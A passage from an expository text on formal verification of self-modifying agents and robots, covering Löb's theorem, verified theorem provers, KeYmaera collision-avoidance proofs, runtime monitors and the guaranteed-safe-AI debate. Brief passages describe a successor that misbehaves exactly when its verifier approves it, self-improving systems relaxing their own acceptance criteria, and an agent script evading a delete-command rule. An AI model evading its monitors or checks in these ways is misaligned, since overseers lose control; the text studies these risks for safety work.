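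The assumption is that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountable size that one cannot reach by collecting all the subsets of a smaller set or by uniting fewer than that many smaller sets. A set of this size provides a model of the inner logic, in which everything the inner logic proves is true. The software proves that φ means the same inside the model as outside. It can prove this even when φ is false, and the theorem then implies, under the assumption, that φ has no proof in the inner logic.

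This works only once, because a proof in the inner logic cannot use the same assumption. To repeat it, Fallenstein and Kumar use a statement LCA(t), which requires t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. Safe(t, v) means that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. They prove the following principle:

*If HOL proves ∀t (LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)), then ∀t (LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t, v)).*

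Suppose the initial system v₀ installs an update v only with a proof of ∀t (LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)). If t + 1 inaccessible cardinals exist, every such update is safe for t further updates. The initial system is then safe for t + 1 updates, provided that someone has checked its behaviour up to the first replacement. This gives

LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t + 1, v₀)

so v₀ itself meets the condition it imposes on its updates. Each act of trust costs one cardinal but also leaves one update fewer to worry about, and the two changes cancel out. An update can use the same principle in its own proof, so it may include an equally general replacement mechanism.

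These guarantees require strong assumptions. A guarantee for 100 updates relies on 100 inaccessible cardinals, and a guarantee for every finite number of updates relies on arbitrarily many. If ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent, it cannot prove that even one inaccessible cardinal exists. Fallenstein and Kumar note that it is enough to add to ZFC the much stronger assumption that a Mahlo cardinal exists. Set theorists routinely use such assumptions, but they are an unusual basis for guaranteeing that a file is safe. Fallenstein and Kumar automated the proofs of the reflection principles and left building an actual self-modifying system to future work.

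### Milawa and the fixed outside checker

Engineers who replace one verified program with another normally rely on a proof checker outside both. In Milawa, a theorem prover that extends itself, each proof checker has to accept a proof about the next one before Milawa installs it. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes the kernel, which is 1,700 lines of Lisp. When Milawa starts, it replaces the kernel's proof checker with a series of more powerful ones, up to level 11. The later checkers can do in one step what takes the kernel many, such as rewriting a formula with a list of rules.

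Davis and Myreen then used HOL4 to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's source code implements this logic, and that a Lisp system called Jitawa runs the code correctly. Jitawa consists of 8,200 lines of verified machine code for x86 processors. Together, the proofs show that Milawa can never prove a false statement when it runs on Jitawa, however it extends itself. The proofs do not cover a 200-line C program that allocates memory at the start, or whether the physical processor behaves like HOL4's model of it. They also depend on HOL4 itself being correct.

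Milawa's chain of checkers avoids Löb's theorem because each step requires a weaker claim than the reservoir agent needed. A new checker must satisfy

Prov_new(φ) → Prov_old(φ)

so anything the new checker accepts already had a proof, possibly a much longer one, under the old checker. Nothing in this formula concerns whether φ is true. The chain could therefore continue without limit, but it would only make proofs shorter and never yield a theorem that the kernel could not have proved.

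An agent that acts on proved theorems needs to know that they are true. For the proof checker Milawa, this has been proved in HOL4, which uses a stronger theory. If engineers accept the HOL4 proof, they can build a reservoir controller that acts only on proofs that Milawa accepts. They can also allow any number of updates to the controller, as long as no update changes Milawa or the rule that requires the controller to use it.

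The difficulty returns if the controller must approve its successors using only Milawa's logic. To approve a successor that acts on Milawa's proofs, the controller would need step 2 for that logic, which Löb's theorem rules out. The engineers could give the controller the HOL4 result as an extra axiom, but it would then reason in a stronger theory than its successor, as in the descending chain. If the successor received the axiom too, the controller would need to establish that the enlarged theory was sound. A fixed outside checker therefore does not show how a chain of agents could keep approving successors when each agent may replace the checker.

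Fallenstein and Kumar suggest an extensible version of HOL that would require a proof that each new checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only true statements. This version would allow new checkers to be stronger than the old ones. It would also need assumptions like those in their operating system example.

### Limited searches

A real successor can search only through proofs up to some length k. For any fixed k, T can prove that if good(β) has a proof of at most k symbols, then good(β) is true. It can do this, for example, by listing every string up to that length and checking which ones are proofs. If one of them proves good(β), T proves it too, and if none does, the implication is trivially true. With an alphabet of 50 symbols and k = 1,000, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings to check. There may be quicker arguments for particular cases, but the agent would need a new one whenever a successor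 had a higher limit.

A single argument for all limits runs into a bounded version of Löb's theorem, due to Andrew Critch. Suppose T proves that, for all sufficiently large k, a statement φₖ is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols. Then φₖ does have such a proof once k is large enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates the theorem with a weaker requirement on the proof system. Critch had assumed that T can verify a proof of length ℓ with another proof whose length grows only in proportion to ℓ. The new version needs only a polynomial bound, which the paper proves.

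Löb's theorem can also help two agents cooperate. *Math for AI safety* describes FairBot, a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will. Suppose it plays against a copy of itself, and let φ be "both cooperate". If φ has a proof, both programs find it and cooperate, so Prov(φ) → φ is provable. By Löb's theorem, φ is provable, so both cooperate. If proof length is limited, two copies still cooperate when the limit is large enough.

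FairBot can prove Prov(φ) → φ because a proof of φ causes both programs to make φ true. This reasoning doesn't apply to a claim such as "closing the gates in a flood is safe", because proving the claim doesn't make it true.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies agents that accept a change to themselves only after verifying it. The difficulty is again self-reference. For example, a proposed new version could run the verifier on its own code and misbehave exactly if the verifier approves it. The paper argues that better measures of performance cannot solve this problem. It instead restricts the agent to a finite set of proposals and a limited evaluation of each. A reservoir agent could run 100 candidate controllers in simulation for a million steps each and keep the best. The result would be reliable for those million steps but would not show what the controller does at the next step.

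### Logics without one of the three facts

The derivation of Löb's theorem applies to belief as well as proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if agents can form sentences that refer to their own beliefs. One is KD45, which several of the provers for agent programs use. KD45 contains versions of all three facts about provability, with "the agent believes φ", written Bφ, in place of Prov(φ). It also assumes that beliefs are consistent, which is written B⊥ → ⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction. By Löb's theorem, ⊥ then follows. The proofs about the two consumers are safe because no formula in their system refers to itself.

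The paper proposes two logics that avoid the obstacle by dropping one of the conditions behind Löb's theorem. Depending on the condition, an agent may believe something without believing that it does, or may fail to combine two of its beliefs. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the agent must prove. A consistent logic of self-trust is useful to the reservoir agent only if the agent can still draw a conclusion about the water level from its successor's proofs.

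### Trust based on probability

Many people object that real agents would never demand a proof before trusting a successor. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The reservoir agent might be 99 percent sure that any proof of good(β) in T would be correct. Löb's theorem requires a proof of that statement, not just a high probability, so nothing follows about good(β). Being 99 percent sure that any proof of the contradiction 0 = 1 would be correct means only that the agent sees a 1 percent chance that T is inconsistent, which is roughly how most mathematicians trust their axioms.

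The source of a doubt determines how quickly it accumulates along a chain of successors. If every successor uses T, they all share the same 1 percent doubt about T, and it does not grow. But if each generation brings new software with an independent 1 percent chance of a serious fault, the chance that 100 generations avoid one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. To make a billion modifications with a total risk of 1 percent, an agent must keep the average risk per modification to about one in 100 billion. Testing cannot establish a risk that low, so an agent that modifies itself often would still have good reason to use proofs where it can.

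Avoiding Löb's theorem also does not by itself show that a probabilistic agent will trust its successors. Armstrong gave no result showing this, but Demski and colleagues sketch some for agents that maximize expected utility. They define an agent as trusting its later self if the agent would not prefer to modify that later self. Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in.

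In one version of UDT, the agent chooses a whole policy at once, with an action for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that the environment is fair, meaning that utility depends on what the agent does and not on how it reaches its decisions. Any policy that includes self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without it. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it might do so when the two options are tied. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in a single calculation, so no decision has to rely on a later one.

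The other version chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but can lead to poor coordination. In one example, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which it pressed, and chooses again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent believes with probability p that it pressed red the first time, pressing red the second time has an expected value of 5p dollars and pressing green 10(1 − p) dollars. It therefore chooses red if p is greater than 2/3, although pressing green twice would have been better.

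An agent with this weakness has a reason to rewrite itself, so Demski and colleagues assume that such coordination problems never occur. Under this assumption, they prove that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself. They call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good. They also try other assumptions, for example that a modification changes the response to only one observation and cannot trigger further modifications. They present all these results as preliminary sketches and say that such theorems are far from yielding significant practical advice.

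*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a system based on language models may revise the mechanism that selects its next version. The new mechanism might relax the criteria for accepting changes or consider changes that the old one excluded, so any guarantee about the old mechanism must be checked again for the new one. According to the survey, how safeguards can persist over long sequences of such updates is an open question.

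## A robot among obstacles: what a proof about a model guarantees

In most of the earlier examples, the world changed in steps, one for each action. A real robot moves continuously, and whether it hits a wall depends on its speed, its brakes and how quickly it reacts. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues took all three into account when they proved that a wheeled robot avoids collisions. They used the theorem prover KeYmaera, which researchers had already applied to highway traffic, aircraft collision avoidance and the European Train Control System (*Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, 2012).

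The proofs specify when the robot may accelerate, but not how it chooses among the permitted actions. The robot therefore does not have to be a deductive agent, but the proofs also cover one that chooses by proving theorems, provided that it always decides in time.

### Adding motion to a program

KeYmaera uses differential dynamic logic, which resembles the dynamic logic that Alechina and colleagues used for the cleaner with two rooms. It has the same symbols for sequence, choice, test and repetition, and [ρ]φ again means that φ is true after every complete execution of ρ. The new elements deal with numbers and motion:

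| Program | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | give x the value of e |
| x := \* | give x an arbitrary value |
| {x′ = e & F} | let x change at the rate e for any length of time, as long as F holds |

Suppose first that the robot drives straight towards an obstacle at distance d. Its speed is v and its acceleration is a. It can accelerate at the rate A, brake at the rate b, and makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. The controller is

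a := −b ∪ (?v = 0; a := 0) ∪ (?safe; a := A)

The robot may always brake, may stay where it is if it has stopped, and may accelerate if the condition *safe* holds. After each decision it moves:

t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε}

The distance shrinks at the rate v, the speed changes at the rate a, and t measures the time since the last decision. The condition v ≥ 0 keeps a braking robot from rolling backwards, and t ≤ ε ensures that the controller decides again within time ε. Without a limit on t, the controller might never run again, and no proof of safety would be possible.

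Let *drive* be one decision followed by one period of motion. The specification is then [drive\*] d > 0. Formulas of this kind missed the states in the middle of a plan in the proofs about the two-room cleaner, but this one covers every moment of the journey. The motion may end at any time up to ε, so each moment is the end of some execution.

### The distance the robot needs

The condition *safe* is

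d > v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

and the theorem for the straight line is

d > v²/2b → [drive\*] d > 0

The proof uses induction, and the specification d > 0 is too weak for it, because a robot one centimetre from a wall at full speed satisfies it and then crashes. The stronger property that works, called the invariant, is d > v²/2b, which means that the obstacle is farther away than the robot's braking distance. Each of the controller's three choices preserves it:

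- If the robot brakes, d falls at the rate v, and so does v²/2b. The difference between them stays the same, so it remains positive.
- If the robot has stopped and stays where it is, nothing changes.
- If the robot accelerates for a time t, its speed becomes v + At and its distance d − vt − At²/2. The invariant then requires d − vt − At²/2 > (v + At)²/2b. Rearranging this gives d > v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(At²/2 + vt). The right side is largest when t = ε, and in that case the inequality is exactly *safe*.

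By induction the invariant holds at every moment, and since v²/2b is never negative, d is always positive.

With v = 1 m/s, A = b = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, the required distance is 0.71 m. In the worst case, the robot accelerates for 0.1 seconds, covers 0.105 m, reaches 1.1 m/s, and then needs 0.605 m to stop. If a deductive agent's prover could take a full second, the robot would need 3.5 m. Mitsch and colleagues also solve for the speed at a fixed distance. With ε = 0.05 s, they calculate that the robot may drive at up to 1.48 m/s in a corridor with the nearest obstacle 1.25 m away, and at up to 0.61 m/s in a doorway with the nearest obstacle 0.25 m away.

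### Curves and progress

Their actual theorem concerns a robot that drives along circular arcs in two dimensions. Its conclusion is [dw] ‖p − o‖ > 0, where p is the robot's position, o is an obstacle's position and *dw* is the program. The program picks o arbitrarily before each decision to accelerate, so the proof covers any number of stationary obstacles. The robot must start at rest and must not already be touching an obstacle. The printed starting condition omits the second requirement, but Mitsch and colleagues note that any starting condition that implies the invariant will do.

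Exact solutions for motion along an arc contain sines and cosines, which would take the proof outside the decidable part of arithmetic. KeYmaera can instead prove properties directly from the differential equations. For example, let (x, y) be the direction the robot faces. When the robot turns at rate ω, x′ = −ωy and y′ = ωx, so x² + y² changes at rate −2ωxy + 2ωxy = 0. The direction vector therefore keeps its length of 1, and neither coordinate of the robot's position can change faster than its speed v. This confines the robot to a square around its previous position, and the robot is safe if the obstacle is far enough outside that square.

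The square can be much too large. A robot driving at 4 m/s around a circle with a circumference of 2 m is never more than 0.64 m from its starting point, but with a reaction time of one second the square allows for it to move 4 m away. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved another version of the theorem that also uses the distance between the obstacle and the circle.

The researchers had to supply the invariants themselves, but KeYmaera carried out 85 percent of the proof steps automatically, and most of the others were simple arithmetic manipulations. The result holds for all values of A, b and ε at once. AJPF explored a finite number of states, whereas this robot has infinitely many possible positions and speeds.

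A robot that never moves also satisfies the theorem. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved separately that the robot *can* reach a waypoint on a straight road without overshooting it, and that it can cross an intersection. For the intersection, they had to assume that other traffic keeps moving at some minimum speed, because a vehicle parked in the middle would block the robot forever.

### Moving obstacles and inaccurate sensors

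No controller can prevent every collision with obstacles that move, since a car can run into a robot that is standing still. Mitsch and colleagues weaken the specification to

v ≠ 0 → ‖p − o‖ > 0

which means that the robot never collides while it is moving. They call this passive safety. The only assumption about obstacles is that none moves faster than V. While the robot reacts and brakes, an obstacle may come towards it at this speed, so the required distance becomes

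v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

With V = 1 m/s and the earlier values, this is 1.91 m. The robot may take 1.2 seconds to stop, and in that time the obstacle covers the additional 1.2 m.

A robot with passive safety can still stop right in front of an approaching vehicle. A stricter version of the theorem guarantees that the robot leaves obstacles enough room to brake, given assumptions about their brakes and reaction time. Further versions allow for bounded errors in the robot's measurements and braking. The table shows how the required distance changes for a robot moving at 1 m/s. Obstacles move at up to 1 m/s in every row except the first.

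| What the model allows for | Required distance |
|---|---|
| stationary obstacles only | 0.71 m |
| moving obstacles | 1.91 m |
| position readings that are wrong by up to 0.1 m | 2.01 m |
| speed readings that are wrong by up to 0.1 m/s | 2.14 m |
| obstacles that need 0.5 s to react and then brake at 1 m/s² | 2.91 m |
| brakes that may deliver only half their normal force | 3.62 m |

Each weaker assumption requires the robot to keep a greater distance. The robot needs only an upper limit, V, on how fast pedestrians can move, not a prediction of what they will do, but the limit has to hold for every pedestrian. Mitsch and colleagues suggest that V could instead be set two standard deviations above the mean of a statistical distribution of speeds, which would give a probability of safety rather than a guarantee. If the speeds are normally distributed, about 2 percent of obstacles are faster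 than that.

### What happens when the model is wrong

Suppose the robot uses the theorem for stationary obstacles with b = 1 m/s², but the floor is wet and the brakes achieve only 0.5 m/s². It drives at 1 m/s with a wall just over 0.71 m ahead and decides to accelerate, as the proof permits. After 0.1 seconds it starts to brake from 1.1 m/s, and it hits the wall at almost 0.8 m/s. The proof is valid, but the robot used the wrong value of b. With the true value, the formula would have required a distance of about 1.32 m.

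The proof cannot establish that b is 1 m/s², that no obstacle exceeds V, or that the sensors detect every obstacle. Detecting obstacles is part of the transduction problem. A laser scanner may miss a glass door, for example. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), a safety proof applies to the physical system only to the extent that the model is adequate.

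Some of these assumptions are easy to test because they concern a single number. An engineer can measure the braking distance on many floors and choose b with a margin. Omissions from the model are harder to notice. Mitsch and colleagues model their robot as moving in a plane, so a staircase going down does not count as an obstacle, and a robot that falls down it has not violated the specification.

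### Smith and Fetzer on the limits of verification

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of approaching Soviet missiles. The radar had picked up the rising moon. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, used this incident to argue that proofs about programs cannot provide the assurance people expect from them. He saw no reason to think that writing a formal specification for the system and proving that the program satisfied it would have revealed the problem with the moon.

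Smith argues that a program relates to the world only through a model. The program and its specification both use the model's terms. A proof shows that the two are compatible, but does not address how the model relates to the world. Smith adds that nobody has a theory of that relationship. Model theory, a branch of logic, does not provide one because it studies how formulas relate to models. He considers it "between misleading and immoral" to call this kind of proof a proof of correctness, and suggests the term "relative consistency" instead.

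The specification may also fail to express what its author wanted. Smith imagines a program that must find two numbers whose product is a given number. Given 14, it answers 1 and 14. If the author then rules out 1, the program can still answer −1 and −14. As in the METATEM railway station example, the formula was easy to satisfy in an unintended way.

Smith does not think better models would remove the difficulty. A model has to leave out most of the world to be usable, but an action takes place in the whole of it. Simulations have the same weakness, since they run on a model. He therefore puts more trust in long experience with a program in its real setting, where people expect some failures and can correct them. Nobody could gain that experience with the missile defence system the United States was planning at the time, and his warning was mainly about such systems.

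James Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, made a related objection about the computer itself. He argued that one can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that no deduction can guarantee what a program will do when it runs on a machine, because running it is a causal, physical process. He concluded that no method of guaranteeing a program's performance could be both completely reliable and generally applicable, even in theory.

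Fetzer's article provoked angry replies. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the same journal, objected that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Hähnle's *Program and Code* removes an ambiguity by using "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what runs on a machine. With this distinction, both sides can accept that a proof about a program is conclusive and that a claim about code also needs evidence about the machine. Fetzer is right that no proof about the robot can rule out a broken brake cable. An engineer's calculations for a bridge cannot rule out physical defects either, and people do not conclude that the calculations are useless.

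In a draft reply, *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, McCarthy (1989) compared verification with applied mathematics, using the example of a program that directs aircraft as they land. What he calls an illocutionary specification concerns only the program's inputs, outputs and stored data. For example, the program must not clear an aircraft to land before the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program satisfies such a specification is a purely mathematical question. A perlocutionary specification concerns effects in the world, such as all aircraft landing safely. Whether the program meets it also depends on the sensors, the radio and whether the pilots obey. McCarthy pointed out that a theory of these factors may let us prove that a program that meets the first specification also meets the second.

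The proof about the ground robot is of this kind. It uses the equations of motion to connect an illocutionary specification, "accelerate only if the measured distance exceeds the limit", to a perlocutionary one, "never hit an obstacle". AJPF's results about what an agent believes are also illocutionary.

Smith concedes that trying to prove a program correct usually forces its designers to state their model explicitly, and that they often discover mistakes in the process. In the wet floor example, the proof turns a vague hope that the robot can stop in time into a claim about b that someone can check with a tape measure. Stating the model explicitly does not help with the moon, which nobody had thought to include.

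### Checking the assumptions while the robot runs

A robot can also check some of its assumptions as it drives. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed the ModelPlex method, which uses a theorem prover to derive a monitor from a verified model. The monitor reads the robot's sensors at regular intervals and checks whether the model allows the latest change.

*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) gives the logical form of the condition. If x stands for the variables at one reading and x⁺ for the values at the next, the monitor has to check

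⟨α⟩(x = x⁺)

where α is one pass through the model, such as *drive*. The formula means that at least one execution of α leads from the old values to the new ones. Evaluating it directly would be too slow, because α contains differential equations and arbitrary choices. The prover therefore converts it, before the robot starts, into a condition that uses only arithmetic and implies the original formula.

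A monitor can also check the controller's decisions before the robot carries them out. When an unverified controller decides to accelerate, the monitor tests the same inequality as *safe* and makes the robot brake if the test fails. The proof then covers the robot even if unverified software, such as a neural network, proposes its actions.

On the wet floor, the robot starts to brake at 1.1 m/s. The model predicts a speed of 1.0 m/s a tenth of a second later, but the speedometer shows 1.05 m/s, so the monitor detects the problem almost at once. By then the wall is 0.5 m away, and the robot needs 1.1 m to stop. The emergency response is to brake, which the robot is already doing. Detecting a false assumption helps only if the robot still has a safe action left. The monitor would have been more useful if the robot had braked on the same floor earlier, when nothing was in front of it.

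Monitors also rely on the sensors. If the laser scanner misses a glass door, its readings are exactly what the model predicts for an empty corridor. The radar at Thule has the same problem. If a model allows for a large missile attack, readings that look like one do not contradict the model.

In 2018 Angelo Ferrando, Louise Dennis and colleagues described a similar method for BDI agents verified with AJPF. They write a formal description of the sequences of events that can occur in the environment, and use it both to generate the agent's inputs during model checking and as a monitor during operation. If a sequence outside the description occurs, the monitor reports that the verification no longer applies. The car platoon's early environment model contained no failed lane changes, so such a monitor would have given a warning at the first one on the road, although the agent would still have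 had no plan for it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

AI researchers have been having much the same argument since 2024. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed that AI systems should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. Their approach has three parts: a world model, which describes how the AI system affects its environment; a safety specification; and a verifier, which establishes that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. For the ground robot, the world model consists of the equations of motion and the limits on speed and error, the specification is ‖p − o‖ > 0, and the verifier is KeYmaera.

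For Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model can be incomplete as long as it covers every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution. Mitsch and colleagues do this by replacing a pedestrian's intentions with a maximum speed. But caution restricts the robot's movement. If the robot had to allow for obstacles moving at 40 m/s, it could not start moving unless all of them were more than 8 m away.

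Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* raises two objections. The first is that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which a prover could derive what will happen. The second is that, even with such rules, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the world's initial state. Dickson writes that engineers have known about these limits for decades, and he finds it puzzling that leading advocates of verification in AI safety have mostly dismissed them.

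Biology is the hardest case. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes proposals that require a formal model of the human body as far beyond the state of the art. Scientists do not know what much of human RNA does, for instance. Caution cannot replace this knowledge, because a verifier that assumed every unfamiliar molecule might be poisonous would reject every new drug. The speaker favours using AI to write verified software, but not as a replacement for other work on AI safety.

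Steve Omohundro replied to Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He agreed with most of the specific points but drew different conclusions, partly because he expects much more powerful adversaries over the next decade and AI systems that are far better at mathematics. For self-driving vehicles, Omohundro wants formal models at every level, from the chips to effects on society, such as someone taking over many vehicles to block roads. Manufacturers would supply certificates that let a machine check the reasoning easily, but Dickson's objection concerns the premises. A formal model of how people might misuse cars would be much harder to test than a braking distance.

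Better provers do not resolve this disagreement, because a safe system may have no proof of its safety. Some people argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that such a proof always exists and only takes effort to find, but the theorem applies only to statements that are true in every model of the axioms. A robot may be safe because its floor always happens to be dry. If the axioms do not include this fact, an AI mathematician cannot prove from them that the robot is safe.

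Smith's article uses Terry Winograd's distinction between "systematic domains", such as warehouse inventories or the flight paths of aircraft approaching an airport, and situations that depend on human intentions, such as negotiations. In systematic domains, the relevant objects and properties are fairly clear in advance. The case for guaranteed safe AI is strong in these domains, and the ground robot is already an example. For a general-purpose system that talks to millions of people, nobody has proposed a limit that is as simple as V and still useful.

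### What researchers had demonstrated by 2026

Some demonstrations do not involve the physical world. *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, describes a neural network that learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the algorithm from the network as Python code, and the researchers used Dafny to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. It has an exact specification and needs no world model, so it does not answer Dickson's objections. The speaker also proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, as the law does for drugs, although the bounds for drugs come from clinical trials rather than proofs.

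Other researchers want AI systems to learn the world model from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes an agent that would refine a predictive model as it acts and build a symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. The paper cites partial results, including learned models whose error can be measured and methods that improve an agent's behaviour with a guarantee of safety. It does not claim that anyone has combined these components into a complete system.

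*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, October 2026), a survey of 163 works, stresses that predictive accuracy alone does not make a learned model safe to rely on. Mistakes can enter through the observations, the model's memory, its predictions, the planning or the execution, and later updates can preserve them. The theorem about inaccurate position readings shows why average accuracy is not enough, because it requires every reading to be within 0.1 m of the true position. A sensor with an average error of one centimetre does not meet this requirement if it is occasionally wrong by a metre, and the robot may be next to a wall when that happens.

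Several recent systems check the individual actions of agents based on language models against formal rules. AgentSpec, by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun (released in 2025, published at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026), lets a designer write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. One rule might make the agent ask its user for confirmation before it runs a command that deletes files. In VeriGuard, by Lesly Miculicich and colleagues (2025), a language model writes the code that checks the actions, and a program verifier proves that this code meets formal conditions. These systems verify that a proposed action, as they represent it, complies with the rules. They do not prove that the rules express what the user wants or that the action will have the expected effect. If the agent runs a script called *tidy* that deletes files, a rule about delete commands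 will not stop it unless the checker also examines what the script does.
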